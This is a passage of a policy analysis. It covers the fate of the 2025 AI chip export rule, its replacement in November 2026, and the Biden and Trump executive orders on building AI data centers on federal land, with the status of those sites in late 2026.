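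Countries whose chip purchases were capped objected to their category as well as to the caps themselves. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, although all 27 belong to a single market. Two European commissioners argued that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits, and Polish ministers asked why Poland, a NATO ally that spent heavily on defense, was in the same category as countries that had no alliance with the United States.

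By the end of 2024, xAI had put 100,000 GPUs in one building in Memphis. The basic cap of 50,000 would have ruled out a cluster of that size in Poland or India unless a validated end user built it, though the administration could answer that few countries under the cap would have needed 50,000 GPUs soon. BIS never fully explained why it exempted some allies but not others. Its stated concerns, such as weak export enforcement, might have justified denying a particular country an exemption, but they were hard for outsiders to check.

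The rule also fit awkwardly with Biden's warning about a tech-industrial complex. The largest American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were best able to meet the conditions for universal status. Smaller rivals and foreign companies would have found the security rules more expensive and the caps more restrictive.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Kharon, a company that sells data on trade risks, reported that BIS called the requirements "burdensome". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarizes three guidance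 documents that BIS issued the same day, on the use of American chips to train AI models, on smuggling, and on China's own advanced chips.

Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a trip during which American companies and Gulf governments announced large AI deals. A preliminary agreement reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Biden's rule would have set the country's basic cap at about 50,000 H100 chips over three years.

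The rule itself remained in the regulations. BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to replace it for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew the replacement on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The delay caused legal confusion. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The chip export rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations (Hogan Lovells, 2026), and BIS then said it would not enforce the rule, so some companies could have concluded that they no longer needed the license. On 31 May 2026, BIS told them that they still needed it because the requirement was older than Biden's rule.

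Meanwhile the administration had relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, eased the review of license applications for some chips. Trump had said a month earlier that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS repealed most of Biden's rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. BIS noted in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the old rule. Biden's limits were therefore never tested in practice, and nobody can know whether they would have reduced smuggling or pushed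 buyers toward Huawei.

Two parts of the rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One lets companies send chips abroad for manufacturing, testing and storage without a license, except to embargoed countries. The other gives the United States authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. Before Biden's rule, this authority covered fewer destinations. It matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's chips, and many of them never enter the United States. The Trump administration needs this authority for its own export controls.

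The new rule focuses on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100 chips, less than half of what Biden's rule let a single buyer import each year without a license. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among data centers that function as one system.

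In this respect, the Trump administration's rule is stricter than Biden's. It applies to running models as well as training them, though BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

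BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. It restored earlier requirements for a longer list of countries, but these do not apply to most of the countries under Biden's caps, including Poland and Switzerland. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licenses for the five added countries if exporters report the shipments.

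Malaysia, for example, no longer has a cap, so a local company could in principle get a license for 100,000 GPUs. But a university ordering 1,000 would probably need a license too, because BIS removed most of the exceptions that Biden's rule had created. An American cloud company can build there without getting a license or keeping to the 7% limit, as long as it does not rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

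In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the change and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. Trump's officials thus accepted two of the Biden administration's arguments, that smugglers were using third countries and that remote access was a loophole. They rejected the argument Biden himself had made at the State Department for keeping AI computing power at home, and the new rule does not require American companies to keep any share of theirs there.

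## The order on AI data centers on federal land

The chip export rule limited how much computing power American companies could build abroad. A day later, Biden signed the data center order to help them build more at home. He had left the rule to his officials, but he issued a written statement on the order in his own name.

In the statement that opens the archived page *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden said "We will not let America be out-built" and that the country should not "sacrifice critical environmental standards" to stay ahead. He promised that the new data centers would put no new costs on American families and that small businesses and startups would get some of the computing power. He ended by praising a "renewed partnership between the government and industry", though in his farewell address the next evening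 he warned about the same industry's power.

The statement is followed on the same page by a longer White House fact sheet, which staff wrote in the administration's name. Two of the phrases that best explain the order come from the fact sheet, not from Biden: that AI is "too important to be offshored", and that the lease terms were meant to "hold AI developers accountable".

### Sites, competitions and deadlines

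The order covered "frontier" data centers, meaning those able to develop AI models roughly as advanced as the best of their time, according to the text in AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order set no minimum size, but the fact sheet referred to "gigawatt-scale" data centers. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

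The Defense and Energy Departments were to look for land close to high-voltage power lines with spare capacity, preferably near communities that wanted a data center and away from places with polluted air. Companies would then compete for leases. The winners would build at their own expense and own the buildings, while the government kept the land.

| Deadline or target | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible |
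| 15 March 2025 | Interior identifies land for clean power plants, including at least five geothermal zones |
| 31 March 2025 | Defense and Energy open competitions, which close within 30 days |
| 30 June 2025 | Defense and Energy announce the winners and set up the leasing process |
| End of 2025 | Agencies finish issuing construction permits |
| 1 January 2026 | Developers start building |
| 31 December 2027 | Data centers run at full capacity |

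The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, which usually include leasing land for a huge data center. A company building on private land can often avoid this review, so using federal land can slow a project. Biden's order therefore directed the Defense Department to study the general effects of AI data centers once, so that agencies could reuse the results at each site. Part of the speed the order promised would only have made up for the delay caused by using federal land.

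### What developers owed in return

The most demanding condition required developers to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour. A one-gigawatt data center running constantly uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. About four gigawatts of solar panels in a sunny place generate that much on an average day, so a company that only had to match its yearly use could build just the panels and run on gas-fired power from the grid at night. To match its use every hour, it would also need about 14 gigawatt-hours of battery storage to get through a 14-hour night, or another source such as wind, geothermal or nuclear power. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

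Developers also had to pay the full cost of new transmission lines, environmental reviews and the eventual dismantling of the site, plus market rent for the land. They had to report who was financing the project, and the government could keep out investors it considered a security risk.

The order also required developers to protect their buildings, computers and model weights according to security standards chosen by the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department. Developers had to sign an agreement letting the institute help evaluate the national security risks of models developed or run at the site. As with the testing rules in Biden's 2023 order, the institute had no power to stop a model's release.

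The order required developers to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips from American factories, or to make a plan to start using American-made ones as soon as practicable. It set no percentage, probably because few American factories could make such advanced chips yet.

The fact sheet went further than the order on wages. It listed paying prevailing wages, the usual local rate for a kind of work, among the obligations the departments would write into contracts. The order gave such wages as one example of the labor standards the departments would consider when choosing among bids, but did not include them in its list of lease terms.

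The order also guaranteed small companies less than Biden had promised. The departments had to help groups of small or medium-sized organizations prepare bids, and had to choose at least one such group's bid if a qualified group applied. Developers had to plan how to rent to startups, on fair terms, any computing power they did not need for training frontier models. The order set no minimum, so a developer that used all its chips for that training would have had nothing to rent out.

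### Objections to the order

A gigawatt data center can strain a region's electricity and water supplies even if its owner pays for every new power line. If demand grows faster than supply, wholesale electricity prices rise for everyone. The clean power condition was a reasonable response, since each data center would have added supply as well as demand. The order was weaker on water because it asked bidders how they would save water and keep local water bills from rising, but did not limit how much they could use.

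These worries have since become a serious political problem for data centers in general. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply from about four months earlier.

Developers also probably could not have built enough clean power by the end of 2027. The order gave agencies until 2035 for new nuclear capacity to serve AI data centers. Companies can install solar panels and batteries within two years, but new power plants often wait longer than that for a grid connection. The Biden administration's partial solution was to put clean plants where old fossil fuel plants already had connections. That might have worked at some sites, but six or more were unlikely to meet the deadline.

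Developers who found the conditions too heavy could build elsewhere. In 2024 xAI had opened its Memphis data center on private land within months, using gas turbines for part of its power. Trump's White House later said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that Biden's order "would have saddled" developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The complaint is accurate about climate but not about DEI. The word "diversity" appears once in the order, in a passage on geology, and the closest provisions to a DEI program are those on labor standards and on consulting tribes and local communities.

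The order also left Biden open to a charge of inconsistency, because it offered land and faster permits to an industry whose power he called a danger the next day. Few companies can pay for a project of this size. One 1.8-gigawatt campus planned in Kentucky will cost more than $100 billion, including its power supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The largest technology firms and investors were therefore best able to bid, and the chip export rule also favored large companies.

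The order had something in common with the military-industrial complex that Eisenhower described, because it would have made the armed forces depend more on a few AI companies and given those companies more reason to care who ran the Pentagon. It required developers to help the government use AI for military and intelligence purposes and to sell the government access to their models at market rates or lower.

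The administration replied that the leases would hold developers to account. This fairly answers the claim that Biden was giving something away, because the companies would have paid market rent and all the costs, and accepted outside evaluation of their models. The departments also had to consult the attorney general on how their choices would affect competition. Biden signed the order containing these safeguards the day before his farewell address, in which he called for safeguards on AI without naming any.

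The order only partly addressed Biden's own warning. The leases would have bound only companies that chose to build on federal land, and none of the terms covered the political spending or media ownership that worried him. The order would have made some AI companies safer and perhaps better for the communities around them, but it probably would also have made them larger.

### Trump's order of July 2025

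Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day but left the data center order in force for six months. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 sites that could host AI data centers, according to its nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). Biden had asked for three sites, and the list came five weeks late. The department also asked companies for information that month, as Bisnow reported in *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*, instead of opening the competitions due by 31 March.

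On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He kept the idea of using federal land, telling the Energy and Interior Departments to offer sites and the Defense Department to competitively lease land on military bases.

Trump dropped all of Biden's lease conditions. His order does not require clean power, model evaluations, security standards for AI laboratories, prevailing wages or American chips, and it reserves nothing for small companies. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar, among the things agencies should help developers build.

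Biden wanted developers to bear the whole cost of their projects, while Trump told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives. Under Trump's order, agencies also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require an environmental review.

Trump later partly restored one of Biden's conditions by announcing a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which AI projects should not raise other customers' electricity bills. The Department of Energy says its Kentucky project is consistent with the pledge. Officials can still negotiate other terms in individual leases, but no presidential order requires them to seek the ones Biden wanted.

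### The federal sites in late 2026

On 24 July 2025, the day after Trump signed his order, the Energy Department chose four of its 16 sites, as Clifford (2025) reported in *US Selects Four Sites on Federal Lands for AI Data Centers*. They were Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department began inviting proposals that autumn, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), about six months behind Biden's timetable.

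The Paducah project is the furthest along. In July 2026 the Department of Energy said it had selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop the 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy to supply the power. NextEra plans two gigawatts of new gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The gas generation would not have met Biden's condition without carbon capture. Kentucky regulators still had to approve the electricity contract, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031.

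At Savannah River, NNSA chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center, powered by gas at first and nuclear energy later. The agency stressed that this was not a final award. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) cites a department spokesman as saying that the department had received proposals for Oak Ridge but was turning them down for now. He said it would concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. The department does not appear to have named a developer for the Idaho site.

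Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, was not among the four sites but now has the largest plans. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus there in March 2026 and held a groundbreaking ceremony. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of it for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028, as Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. SB Energy plans more than nine gigawatts of gas power. OpenAI promised that SB Energy would pay for all grid upgrades, much as Biden's order would have required.

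It is unclear how much of the Portsmouth project will be on federal land. Forster found that SB Energy's permit applications covered just over 1,000 acres of private land around the plant. In late October, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) described newly filed applications for six data center buildings and a large gas plant. If the first buildings go up on private land, the government will have helped mainly by cleaning up the old plant and promoting the project.

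None of these sites is likely to have a frontier data center at full capacity by the end of 2027, Biden's target. Trump removed the conditions that developers might have found too demanding, yet Paducah will still take until 2031. This suggests that the conditions were not the main obstacle, that choosing developers, negotiating leases and building power plants takes years in any case, and that Biden's timetable was unrealistic.

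The Army has moved somewhat faster, with smaller projects. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion, and the Army would receive computing power in exchange for the land, according to Li's *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), citing the Financial Times. The Army planned to have the Fort Bliss data center running in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, and the one at Dugway two years later.

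On 19 November 2026 the Army asked for proposals at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Cook reported that the Army would consider a power plant alone but would reject any plan for a data center without one. The leases would run for 25 years, and companies have until 18 January 2027 to apply.
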